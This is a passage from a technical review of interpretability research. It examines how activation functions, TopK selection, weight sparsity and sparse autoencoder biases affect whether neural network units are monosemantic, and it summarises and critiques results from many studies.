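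Strong positive activations may be even less informative in recent models. Many of these use gated functions such as SwiGLU, where a neuron's output is the product of two weighted sums, one of which first passes through SiLU. The two sums can have four combinations of signs. *GLUScope* (2026), a tool for studying these neurons, shows examples of each combination because what a neuron does can differ considerably between them. Large positive outputs come mainly from cases where both sums are positive, so a judge who looked only at those outputs could miss what the neuron does in the other cases.

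### Shape or normalisation?

Elhage and colleagues changed both the activation function and the normalisation, so a fair comparison has to consider all four combinations:

| | Without the extra LayerNorm | With the extra LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| GeLU | About 35% interpretable | About halfway between 35% and 60%, tested at 16 layers only |
| SoLU | Seemed much more interpretable, but performed like a model 30% to 50% smaller | About 60% interpretable up to 40 layers, with normal performance |

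The two models with the extra LayerNorm provide the best test of shape. The LayerNorm cancels the softmax's denominator, so the models differ only in whether each neuron applies GeLU or x·eˣ. SoLU's advantage here is only about 12 percentage points, or 1.4 standard errors. But the judges saw the SoLU activations before the LayerNorm cancelled the denominator, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the shape of the curve.

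The results for SoLU alone avoid the LayerNorm problem, but Elhage and colleagues describe them as preliminary and give no percentages. SoLU combined with LayerNorm very probably increased the share of neurons that looked interpretable in the smaller models. The evidence that the activation function's shape caused this increase is much weaker.

Normalisation can also matter when the activation function stays the same. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied OPT, a family of language models that have 125 million to 66 billion parameters and all use ReLU. In the early layers of nearly all these models, many neurons never fired on a large and varied collection of text, and others fired only for a few particular tokens. The exception was the 350-million-parameter model, in which every neuron fired at least once and activity was not concentrated on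 a few tokens in the same way.

This model applies LayerNorm after its attention and MLP blocks, while the others apply it before them. Voita and colleagues suggest that this explains the difference. They did not test this by training the same model both ways, and this model's LayerNorm is in a different place from the one added to the SoLU models. Still, the exception suggests that activation functions are best compared with the same normalisation.

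### Later tests of SoLU and related functions

Some later research assumed that SoLU had these benefits. For example, *Neuron to Graph* (2023) used a SoLU model to test a method for explaining neurons, because such models were thought to have more monosemantic neurons. However, a test with a different measure gave the opposite result.

*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) trained eight-layer transformers on written records of chess games. Chess has known features to check against, such as whether there is a white knight on a particular square. With 12 kinds of piece and 64 squares, there are 768 of these features.

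They used two scores, both between 0 and 1. Coverage is the average, over all features, of how well the best neuron and threshold detect each one, counting both false alarms and misses. Reconstruction measures how accurately one can recover the whole board using only detectors that are right at least 95% of the time when they fire. Neither score relies on a person's impression of a few strong activations.

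| Activation function | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeLU | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| ReLU | 0.215 | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| GEGLU (a gated version of GeLU) | 0.209 | 0.255 | 0.394 |

SoLU scored lower than GeLU on both measures, especially on reconstruction. Yang and colleagues conclude that the field needs to re-examine earlier claims about interpretable architectures. However, they don't say whether their SoLU model had the extra LayerNorm. The table also gives only one result per activation function, so we can't tell how much the scores vary between training runs.

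Chess may also be an especially poor fit for SoLU. A board can have up to 32 pieces, so many features are present at once and their neurons weaken each other. This makes it hard to find one threshold that works for every board, and it would be less of a problem with sparser features. A neuron that represents something else, such as a threat to the king, is also not counted, even if it is perfectly monosemantic.

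The same study gives mixed evidence about ReLU. ReLU scored slightly lower than GeLU in the table, but in the team's earlier experiments, making activations sparser usually improved coverage, whether with ReLU or by keeping only the largest activations. In a model that sends each token to two of eight smaller MLPs, replacing GeLU with ReLU raised reconstruction from 0.734 to 0.829 but barely changed coverage (0.424 to 0.418).

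OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* describes a system that uses GPT-4 to write and score an explanation of each neuron. Training models with different activation functions improved the scores, but the announcement doesn't name the functions or say how large the improvement was. High scores mainly reflect a neuron's strongest activations. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the system's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL and found high error rates even among the most confident ones. The explanations also had little or no success in identifying what the neurons cause the model to do.

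TopK keeps only a layer's largest values and sets the rest to zero, which makes the competition harsher than in SoLU. *TopK Language Models* (Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the hidden states passed between layers rather than to the MLP neurons. The models kept 64 values at each position in every layer except the last two.

They measured how selective each hidden dimension was by calculating the entropy of its average activation across the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Lower entropy means that a dimension responds to fewer tokens. In the TopK models, the entropy was between 6 and 7 in the sparse layers, compared with more than 9 in the early layers of the ordinary model and between 8 and 9 near its output. Assuming natural logarithms, a dimension that responded equally to about 670 tokens would have an entropy of 6.5. The dimensions in the sparse layers are more selective,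 but the measure can't show whether the tokens they respond to have a single feature in common.

The more selective models performed considerably worse. In the 24-layer model with 1,024 hidden dimensions, TopK raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 11.8 to 15.0. Takahashi and colleagues describe the results on other tasks as largely on par with the ordinary model, but accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 56% to 31%. Guessing among four answers would give about 25%. In a model with twice as many hidden dimensions, TopK lowered accuracy from 64% to 33%.

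## Recent language models: sparse gating, sparse weights and ordinary neurons

Takahashi and colleagues applied TopK to the hidden states between layers, and their models performed much worse. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) applied TopK to the MLP neurons instead and kept ReLU as the activation function, so its experiment shows how much TopK selection matters when the activation function stays the same. Other recent studies removed the activation function, made the weights sparse, or changed the method for finding circuits in an ordinary model.

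### Selecting neurons while keeping ReLU

Korznikov and colleagues trained five-layer models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each MLP layer computes

MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in · x))

In the main model, each layer has 8,192 neurons, and TopK keeps the eight largest outputs for each token. The formula has no biases, but TopK acts as a threshold that varies with the input. Unlike a negative bias, it does not subtract anything from the outputs it keeps.

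To score a model, the researchers sampled 100 neurons. GPT-4o-mini described each neuron from the text that activated it most strongly. Using only that description, it then had to identify which of twenty new passages activated the neuron. Ten did and ten did not, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 256 | 56.5% |
| ReLU, same loss as the TopK model | 1,024 | 60.5% |
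| ReLU, same width as the TopK model | 8,192 | 66.7% |
| ReLU with TopK | 8,192 | 86.6% |

The last two models differ only in TopK, which raised accuracy by 20 percentage points. Making the ordinary ReLU layers 32 times wider raised it by only 10 points. Each row comes from one training run. Like the SoLU test, this test favoured passages with strong activations, but it also included passages that did not activate the neuron, which the SoLU test lacked.

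Because of selection, the TopK model needed eight times as many neurons as an ordinary ReLU model with the same loss. Korznikov and colleagues also compressed a sparse MLP into a dense one that approximates it. Each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons, so very different neurons can carry out nearly the same computation.

### Replacing the curve with a gate

Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, removed the activation function altogether. In this design, called sgatlin, a selected neuron's output is

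gᵢ · (wᵢ · z)

where z is the layer's input, wᵢ · z is an ordinary weighted sum and gᵢ is a gate. A separate gating network scores all the neurons, uses the eight highest scores as gates and sets the other gates to zero. The layer contains 16 groups of neurons that each do this, so 128 neurons are active for each token.

Scoring every neuron separately would take a lot of computation. In the largest models, each group has 12,544 neurons, which one can picture as a 112-by-112 grid. The network scores only the rows and columns, so it calculates 224 scores per group instead of 12,544. Each neuron's score is the sum of its row and column scores. Only about 0.06% of the neurons are active at a time.

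Schug calls these neurons linear because the layer is linear once the gates are fixed. But each gate is also a weighted sum of the input, so doubling the input quadruples the neurons' outputs as long as the same neurons stay selected. The outputs also change abruptly when neurons switch on or off. The layer can therefore compute nonlinear functions without ReLU or GeLU.

Schug added an activation function to each neuron in models with 1.2 billion parameters, keeping the compute budget the same, to test whether this would help.

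| Activation function | Test perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| None | 18.19 |
| SiLU | 20.64 |
| GeLU | 20.84 |
| ReLU | 21.09 |

All three functions raised perplexity by 13% to 16%. Schug concludes that the selection step is nonlinear enough by itself. That explains why the model can do without an activation function, but not why adding one raises perplexity.

One possible reason is that ReLU outputs zero for any neuron whose weighted sum is negative, even if the gating network has already chosen that neuron, which wastes some of the 128 places. The order of the results fits this explanation, because SiLU lets through larger negative values than GeLU, and ReLU lets through none. But Schug did not test this explanation and reports only one result per function.

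Schug also compared sgatlin with a GeLU MLP, a SwiGLU layer and two mixture-of-experts designs, which send each token to a few of many small networks. Sgatlin's perplexity was competitive at all four compute budgets. But a sparse model can have many more parameters than a dense one at equal compute, so the comparison with the GeLU MLP reflects sparsity as well as the lack of a curved activation function. Sparse models can also take longer to train at equal compute, because current hardware is better suited to dense layers.

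The interpretability study used a four-layer sgatlin model trained on TinyStories. Schug used the list of gates at each token as a record of which neurons were in use, then looked for tokens with similar lists. Characters' names formed a cluster near the pronouns, and punctuation marks and forms of "to be" formed separate clusters. The closest matches for "dog" included other animals, but those for "wore" had no obvious connection to it.

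Another experiment used prompts such as "The turtle was", which the stories often continue with "slow". Schug replaced the gates with those from a prompt about a different noun. This moved the prediction partway towards the other noun's usual adjective. Replacing the gates at the noun had a stronger effect than replacing them at the last word, which suggests that the model retrieves the fact as it processes the noun.

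These results describe combinations of neurons. Schug did not test whether single neurons were monosemantic, and did not repeat the study with a GeLU model. The design may produce some of the clusters, since neurons in the same row or column share part of their score and tend to be active together.

### Training with mostly zero weights

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, November 2025) describes OpenAI models that use GeLU but have very few connections. After each training step, only the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix are kept, and the rest are set to zero. The share kept starts at 100% and usually falls over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remains. Each neuron can then read from only a few entries of the residual stream, which makes it harder for the model to spread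 a concept over many neurons.

The models also have mild activation sparsity. At several points in each layer, including after GeLU, AbsTopK keeps the quarter of values furthest from zero. This improved the trade-off between performance and interpretability, but much stronger activation sparsity made it worse. With sparser weights, more units could be active at once before their features became polysemantic.

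To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks about Python code. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the correct answer. They fixed everything outside the circuit at its average value. They measured each circuit's size by counting its edges, the non-zero weights between the parts that remain, and took the geometric mean of the sizes across tasks.

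The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Part of this difference may come from measuring circuit size by the number of edges. A dense model has 100 edges between ten neurons and the ten residual stream entries they read from. A sparse model with the same neurons and entries has fewer, even if its neurons are no easier to understand.

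With the total number of parameters fixed, keeping fewer non-zero weights made the circuits smaller but raised the pretraining loss. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights reduced both circuit size and loss. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, and the researchers have not managed to preserve interpretability beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

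Parts of a small circuit can also do other things. The circuit for closing strings uses only nine of the 41 edges of its two MLP neurons and two attention channels, and the other 32 may serve other purposes. Gao and colleagues found that some but not all parts of the circuit had a single meaning across the whole training distribution. *Understanding AI from the Inside* credits weight-sparse training with more monosemantic neurons as well as smaller circuits, but the 16-fold figure supports only the claim about circuits.

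Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights on a wide range of text instead of one task. They set an MLP weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the previous word is a verb of speaking". To pass, a rule had to account for at least 75% of the weight's effect while applying to at most half of the text. A rule also failed if restoring the weight only where the rule did not apply recovered more than 25% of the effect.

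| Model | Weights that pass on the text used to write the rule | Weights that pass reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model with the same architecture and data | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The two models trained on stories give the fairest comparison. On the original text, the sparse model's rate is only 1.6 times the dense model's, but on new text it is more than six times as high. Testing only on the original text would therefore have greatly understated the benefit of sparse weights. Even so, 85% of the non-zero weights sampled from OpenAI's model did not pass reliably. Some of these have too little effect to measure well, and others may need a longer description.

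### Small circuits in an ordinary model

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found small circuits in an existing model, Llama 3.1 8B, whose MLP layers use SwiGLU, the gated version of SiLU. In each layer, a final matrix called the down-projection turns the 14,336 neuron activations into the 4,096 numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream.

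Earlier studies had often compared the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with the layer's outputs after the down-projection, which makes neurons look much less useful than they are. When only one neuron is active, a single number describes the layer's state before the down-projection. The down-projection then spreads that neuron's effect across nearly all 4,096 outputs, so a circuit made of outputs may need thousands of parts to capture it. The layer also has a privileged basis only before the down-projection.

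Arora and colleagues tested this on subject–verb agreement. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They estimated how much each neuron contributed to this preference, kept the highest-scoring neurons as the circuit and replaced the rest with their average activations. A good circuit is enough to preserve the preference by itself, and the full model loses the preference when the circuit is removed. They chose the neurons using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types and tested the circuits on 40 new pairs.

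Using integrated gradients, a standard scoring method, circuits of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. A different scoring method, RelP, closed this gap and produced nearly perfect circuits with about 200 neurons. The model and its activation function stayed the same, so these gains came entirely from measuring neuron activations instead of MLP outputs and from changing the scoring method.

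When RelP traces effects back through a neuron, it treats the sigmoid part of SiLU as a constant, so it ignores the change in the slope's sign at the bottom of SiLU's dip. At an input of −2, for example, it uses a slope of 0.12, although the true slope is −0.09. The final tests ran the original model with SiLU intact, so RelP's success doesn't show that the dip is unimportant.

Two Gemma 2 models, which use GeLU in their gates, also had much smaller circuits before the down-projection than after it, so the pattern is not specific to SiLU. But Gemma and Llama differ in many other ways, so the results can't show which function is better for interpretability.

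### A small circuit can use polysemantic neurons

A circuit is sparse if a few neurons are enough for a particular task, but those neurons need not be monosemantic. For example, a neuron that responds to both plural subjects and cooking recipes could be essential to a small circuit for choosing verbs. If the test sentences contained no recipes, the neuron's response to recipes would never appear. Conversely, a circuit could be large even if all its neurons were monosemantic, because a task may depend on hundreds of features.

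Some neurons in the agreement circuits respond to more than one feature. One activates positively at the end of English phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" and negatively on plural words in other languages. Another activates negatively on plural subjects in English, and its positive activations seem to include Spanish and Portuguese verbs meaning "to be able to". A third comes closer to representing a single feature, activating positively on plural nouns in several languages. SwiGLU lets a neuron respond to different features with positive and negative activations because its outputs can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive.

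Single neurons can still have clear effects. In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned version of Llama 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Changing the strength of one neuron switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state for most questions. This shows what the neuron does in these prompts, but it may do something else in other text.

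### Which studies changed the curve?

| Study | Activation function | What changed | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues | ReLU | Selection and width | Accuracy of neuron descriptions |
| Schug | None, SiLU, GeLU or ReLU | Activation function | Perplexity |
| Gao and colleagues | GeLU | Weight sparsity, activation sparsity and size | Edges per circuit |
| Arora and colleagues | SiLU, gated | Place of measurement and scoring method | Neurons per circuit |

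Only Schug changed the curve while keeping the rest of the model the same, and that comparison measured perplexity, not interpretability. The other three studies found large differences in interpretability without changing the curve, so selection, weight sparsity and the method of measurement can each matter a great deal. None of the four studies shows how much these factors matter relative to the curve. They also didn't vary the neurons' starting biases or the position of the curve's minimum.

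The TinyStories models with TopK would be well suited to a direct comparison of activation functions. They could be trained with GeLU instead of ReLU, with and without TopK, and their neurons scored in the same way. TopK would probably make the two functions behave more alike, because the eight largest of 8,192 outputs are almost always positive, so TopK would rarely keep GeLU's negative outputs. Without TopK, those outputs would reach the next layer, and any effect of GeLU's dip below zero should be easier to see.

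## Biases and thresholds in sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) reconstruct a trained network's activations from a few active units. Researchers train them to find monosemantic units, so they are a useful test of how activation functions affect monosemanticity. The main designs differ mostly in how their activation functions cut off small inputs.

An SAE usually has many more units than its input has dimensions, so interference produces small pre-activations in units whose features are absent. A unit that responds to this interference will look polysemantic even if its weights point along a single feature's direction.

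### ReLU and shrinkage

The SAEs of Bricken and colleagues use ReLU units and add an L1 penalty to the reconstruction error:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

Here x is the input, x̂ is its reconstruction and fᵢ is the activation of unit i. Each unit adds its activation times a vector of length 1 to the reconstruction. The fixed length stops the SAE from avoiding the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the vectors to compensate.

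The penalty silences units with small inputs, but, as in the toy decoders, it also makes the remaining activations too small, an effect called shrinkage. If the directions don't overlap, each remaining activation is too small by λ/2. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a unit that reconstructs an input of 1 as 1/2 when λ is 1. A ReLU with a bias of −λ/2 has the same output, so a negative bias has the same drawback.

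Suppose four units receive weighted inputs of 1.0, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The first two inputs come from features that are present at those strengths, and the last two are interference. The table shows each design's outputs and their total squared difference from the true strengths.

| Activation function | Setting | Outputs | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Bias of 0 | 1.0, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.05 |
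| ReLU | Bias of −0.3, or L1 penalty with λ = 0.6 | 0.7, 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.18 |
| Gated | Gate bias of −0.3, size bias of 0 | 1.0, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0 |
| JumpReLU | Threshold of 0.3 | 1.0, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0 |
| TopK | K = 2 | 1.0, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0 |

The negative bias removes both false responses but more than triples the error. The last three designs avoid this by separating whether a unit is active from how strongly it responds.

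### Gated, JumpReLU and TopK units

A gated unit uses its weighted input twice. One copy, with its own bias, determines only whether the unit is on. The other, with a different bias and scale, sets the size of the activation. The L1 penalty applies only to the first copy, so it doesn't shrink the output directly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found almost no shrinkage in gated SAEs, while ReLU SAEs shrank their reconstructions more as the penalty grew.

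Shrinkage explains only part of the gated SAE's advantage in reconstruction over the ReLU SAE. When the researchers froze the directions of a trained ReLU SAE and let it learn new scales and shifts for its activations, the shrinkage disappeared, but most of the gated SAE's advantage remained. The gated SAE must therefore have learned better directions too, and a unit's direction determines which feature it represents.

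A JumpReLU unit outputs its pre-activation if this exceeds a threshold θ, and zero otherwise. The gated units above are equivalent to JumpReLU units because their two copies share the same weights up to a scale factor. In *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), each unit learns its own threshold, and the penalty is λ times the number of active units. If a unit's direction doesn't overlap with the others, dropping an activation of size θ adds θ² to the error and reduces the penalty by λ. The best threshold is therefore √λ, so λ = 0.09 gives the threshold of 0.3 in the table.

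Ordinary gradient descent can't learn this threshold, because for almost every input, a tiny change in θ affects neither the penalty nor the output. But the average loss over many inputs does change smoothly with θ, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate its gradient from the inputs very close to the threshold. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the same design.

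TopK keeps the K largest activations and needs no penalty. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) tested ReLU and TopK SAEs for shrinkage by fixing which units were active and searching for the activation sizes that gave the best reconstruction. The best sizes tended to be larger than the actual ones for ReLU SAEs, but weren't systematically larger or smaller for TopK SAEs.

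TopK's weakness is that it keeps the same number of units for every input. If only the first feature in the example were present and the interference stayed the same, TopK with K = 2 would also keep the false response of 0.2. If three features were present, it would drop one. JumpReLU lets the number vary, but it uses the same thresholds for every input.

### Better reconstruction and monosemantic units

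A more accurate reconstruction doesn't prove that the units are more monosemantic. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could give each possible input its own unit and reconstruct every input perfectly with one active unit, without learning any useful structure.

Simple token patterns predicted over 1.5 times as large a share of activations for TopK units as for ReLU units, and the predictions for TopK units were nearly as precise. This suggests that TopK units have fewer spurious activations.

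Human raters found a smaller difference between gated and ReLU SAEs. In a blinded study by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, raters judged 342 units as interpretable (2 points), possibly interpretable (1) or not interpretable (0). Gated units scored 0.13 points higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. The raters looked mainly at each unit's strongest activations, so they could have missed an improvement in the weak ones, where the designs differ most.

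### Adjusting each bias to a target frequency

L1 penalties and TopK control how many units are active, but not how often each one fires. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues control firing frequency directly with a method called group bias adaptation (GBA).

They model each activation vector as a sum of a few features:

x = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + hₙvₙ

The vᵢ are fixed feature directions, and the strengths hᵢ are never negative and mostly zero. For example, a model about to predict the word "burglary" might combine a feature for a muddy footprint with one for a broken window. The SAE is given only x and has to find the directions.

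Each unit has a target activation frequency, the largest share of inputs on which it should fire. The optimiser trains the weights as usual but leaves the biases alone. They start at zero, and a separate rule updates them, in practice every 50 training steps:

1. For each unit, record how often its pre-activation was positive on recent inputs, and its largest pre-activation r (or zero if none was positive).
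2. If the unit fired more often than its target, subtract 0.01r from its bias, but never let the bias fall below −1.
3. If the unit fired on fewer than one input in a million, add 0.01 times the average r of the active units in its group, but never let the bias rise above 0.

For example, a unit with a target of 10% might fire on 30% of inputs, with a bias of −0.200 and a largest pre-activation of 0.5. The rule would lower its bias to −0.205, whereas subtracting the full 0.5 would silence the unit on all those inputs. If the weights stayed the same, about 69 updates under this rule would halve the largest pre-activation.

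The target is an upper limit on how often a unit fires. With a target of 10%, a unit that fires on 1% of inputs keeps its bias unchanged, since it is neither too active nor silent.

The lower limit of −1 on the bias protects units for very common features. Without it, the rule would keep lowering the bias of a unit whose feature is more common than the highest target, until the unit stopped activating. The limit also stops a loop that Chen and colleagues observed in training, in which the rule lowered a unit's bias, the unit's weights grew to compensate, and the rule lowered the bias again. Every input has length 1 in these experiments and most pre-activations are far below 1, so a bias of −1 is already very restrictive.

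If all units had the same target firing frequency, units for rare features could fire too often, or units for common features too seldom. GBA therefore divides the units into equal-sized groups with different targets. In the paper's illustration, each group's target is half the previous group's, such as 10%, 5% and 2.5%. The main language-model experiments used ten groups with targets from 10% to 0.1%, each about 60% of the previous one.

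### What the recovery theorem requires

Chen and colleagues prove that a simplified version of the method recovers every feature with high probability. After a fixed number of training steps, each feature has its own unit whose weights point almost exactly in that feature's direction. This version has one group with a constant negative bias, so the theorem covers the effect of a well-chosen bias but not the rule for finding it.

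The data must have random feature directions, which are nearly perpendicular in a high-dimensional space. Each input must contain only a few features, and all features must be about equally common. Each feature must also be reasonably strong in a fair share of the inputs that contain it. Finally, two features must rarely occur together. With n features, the share of one feature's appearances that include any other given feature must be well below 1/√n, which is 1% for 10,000 features. In simulations with 256 features, recovery fell sharply as this share approached the limit of about 6%.

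The activation function must be smooth, never decrease and be almost zero for inputs slightly below zero. A sharp version of softplus meets these requirements. ReLU doesn't because it isn't smooth at zero, though Chen and colleagues expect that a finer analysis could include it. GeLU doesn't because it decreases for some negative inputs.

The allowed range of biases depends on the data. Suppose there are 10,000 features and each input contains three of them at equal strength. Ignoring logarithmic factors, each unit must fire on between 1 in 10,000 and about 1 in 460 inputs, which corresponds to a bias between about 4.3 and 3.5 standard deviations of the weighted input below zero. In a space with very few dimensions, feature directions overlap more and the upper limit on the firing frequency is lower.

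The bias has to fall within a range because each training step moves a unit's weights towards a weighted average of the inputs that make it fire. If the bias is too high, most of those inputs lack the unit's feature, and the average mixes many other features. If the bias is too low, the unit misses most appearances of its feature and learns little from the data. With a very low bias, a unit can begin learning a feature only if it starts unusually close to it.

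The theorem needs at least n² units because it relies on width to supply these lucky starts. In the example, it needs about n³ units, or a trillion for 10,000 features. The best unit for each feature then starts with an overlap about six times the typical size, which removes the near-ties that can lead to incidental polysemanticity.

In simulations with 384 features, however, 1,024 units could recover most of them. Chen and colleagues attribute this to an interaction between units. Once one unit has learned a feature, the SAE can reconstruct that feature, so the remaining error no longer pulls other units towards it. The theorem leaves out this interaction because its proof assumes that the outputs are so small that units don't affect one another.

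The simulations also support using groups. When half the features were less common than the rest, recovery with a single group dropped sharply once the rare features appeared less than 0.3 times as often as the common ones. With four groups, the SAE still recovered many of the rare features when they appeared less than 0.1 times as often.

Chen and colleagues believe theirs is the first SAE training method with a recovery guarantee. *On the convergence of group-sparse autoencoders* (2021) is a close precedent. It proves that gradient descent moves the weights of a shallow autoencoder towards the true ones when features occur in groups, and its proof also uses a constant bias.

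Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove a less favourable theorem in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*. They show that SAEs without biases or penalties generally fail to recover the true features unless these are extremely sparse. In one example, two features with opposite directions are present at strengths 1.0 and 0.8. They partly cancel, and the SAE gives them activations of 0.2 and 0. It still reconstructs its input perfectly, so the mistake doesn't raise the loss. A threshold can't help, because the features cancel before they reach the SAE. This theorem is compatible with the one from Chen and colleagues, because theirs assumes nearly perpendicular features that seldom occur together.

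### Results on Qwen2.5-1.5B

Chen and colleagues tested GBA on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained SAEs with about 66,000 units on the outputs of three MLP layers, using roughly 100 million tokens of code or Wikipedia text. All the methods they compared used JumpReLU.

| Compared with GBA | Reconstruction at equal sparsity | Agreement between random starts |
|---|---|---|
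| TopK | About the same | Lower |
| L1 penalty | Worse | Higher in three of four comparisons |
| Bias adaptation with one group | Worse | Not reported |

Replacing JumpReLU with ReLU made GBA's trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity clearly worse, while the results for L1 and TopK hardly changed. This version of JumpReLU uses the bias only to decide whether a unit is on, then outputs the weighted input without the bias. With ReLU, lowering the bias also shrinks the unit's output, so the SAE needs more active units to compensate.

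GBA's results changed little with the number of groups or the lowest target, as long as there were at least ten groups and the highest target was high enough. A highest target of 5% gave worse reconstructions, so GBA's settings still matter, although they need less tuning than K or λ.

To measure agreement, the researchers trained each SAE from three random starts and checked whether each unit in the first run had a close match in both of the others. They examined only the top 0.3% and 0.05% of units (about 200 and 33), ranked either by largest activation or by how far that activation stood out from the unit's usual level. GBA beat L1 only among the 33 units with the largest activations. According to the paper's summary, GBA learns more consistent features than the benchmark methods, but the results clearly support this only for the comparison with TopK.

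They also didn't score how interpretable the units were. They showed one unit that fires just before the word "class" in code, but one example isn't enough to establish that GBA units are more monosemantic than TopK units.

### Do SAEs find the same features twice?

Agreement between SAEs trained from different random starts is an indirect test of whether they find real features. If the data completely determined the features, every run should find the same ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that two SAEs with 131,000 units, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their units, while smaller SAEs trained on Pythia 160M shared 42%. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent across random starts than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity.

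TopK SAEs don't always have low agreement. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) report an average similarity of 0.80 between TopK SAEs trained on language-model activations with suitable design choices. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 30% and 42%, which are shares of matching units.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) compares several SAE designs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 units. It calls a unit stable if a close match appears in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if one appears in at most 5%.

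| Design | Active units per input | Variance explained | Stable units | Unstable units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The design with the best agreement had the worst reconstruction, and SAEs could also agree because they all make the same mistake, so agreement can't be the only measure of success. Explanation scores aren't enough on their own either. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 model with random weights, many units received high explanation scores even though few of them reappeared in other runs.

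Their results also challenge the assumptions behind the recovery theorem. Individual unstable units seldom reappeared from run to run, but together they covered much the same part of the activation space each time. To show how this could happen, the researchers built an artificial dataset with 80 features spread through 32 dimensions and another 20 confined to a single plane. SAEs found the 80 features in nearly every run, but a typical unit for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

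Twenty directions in a plane can't all be nearly perpendicular to each other. Even when they are evenly spread, neighbours are only 18 degrees apart, so the theorem doesn't apply. If language models have similar clusters of features, a better bias may not be enough to give each feature its own unit. Gerasimov and colleagues did not include GBA in their comparison, so we don't know how its agreement compares with that of JumpReLU with learned thresholds.

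### From autoencoders to ordinary networks

Ordinary ReLU networks also lose part of a feature's strength when a bias blocks interference, and larger outgoing weights can only partly make up for it. In the example with four units, the bias reduces values of 1.0 and 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.2. Scaling the outputs so that the first returns to 1.0 raises the second only to 0.29.

However, SAEs and ordinary networks have different training goals. An SAE reconstructs activations that stay fixed while it trains, and its design limits how many units it can use at once. In an ordinary network, the earlier layers keep changing, so a bias that gives the right firing frequency at one point may not do so later. The later layers can also learn to use polysemantic outputs, and the loss doesn't penalise this.

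GBA also removes the biases from the optimiser's control, which could harm an ordinary network. Its upper limit of 0 on biases would have ruled out the 65 neurons with positive biases in Jermyn and colleagues' monosemantic decoders. A version for ordinary networks would have to exempt such neurons or let the optimiser control some of the biases.

The feedback rule has one practical advantage over bias decay, since firing frequencies are easy to measure even when nobody knows the features. But in the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues, a rule of this kind worked no better than decay.
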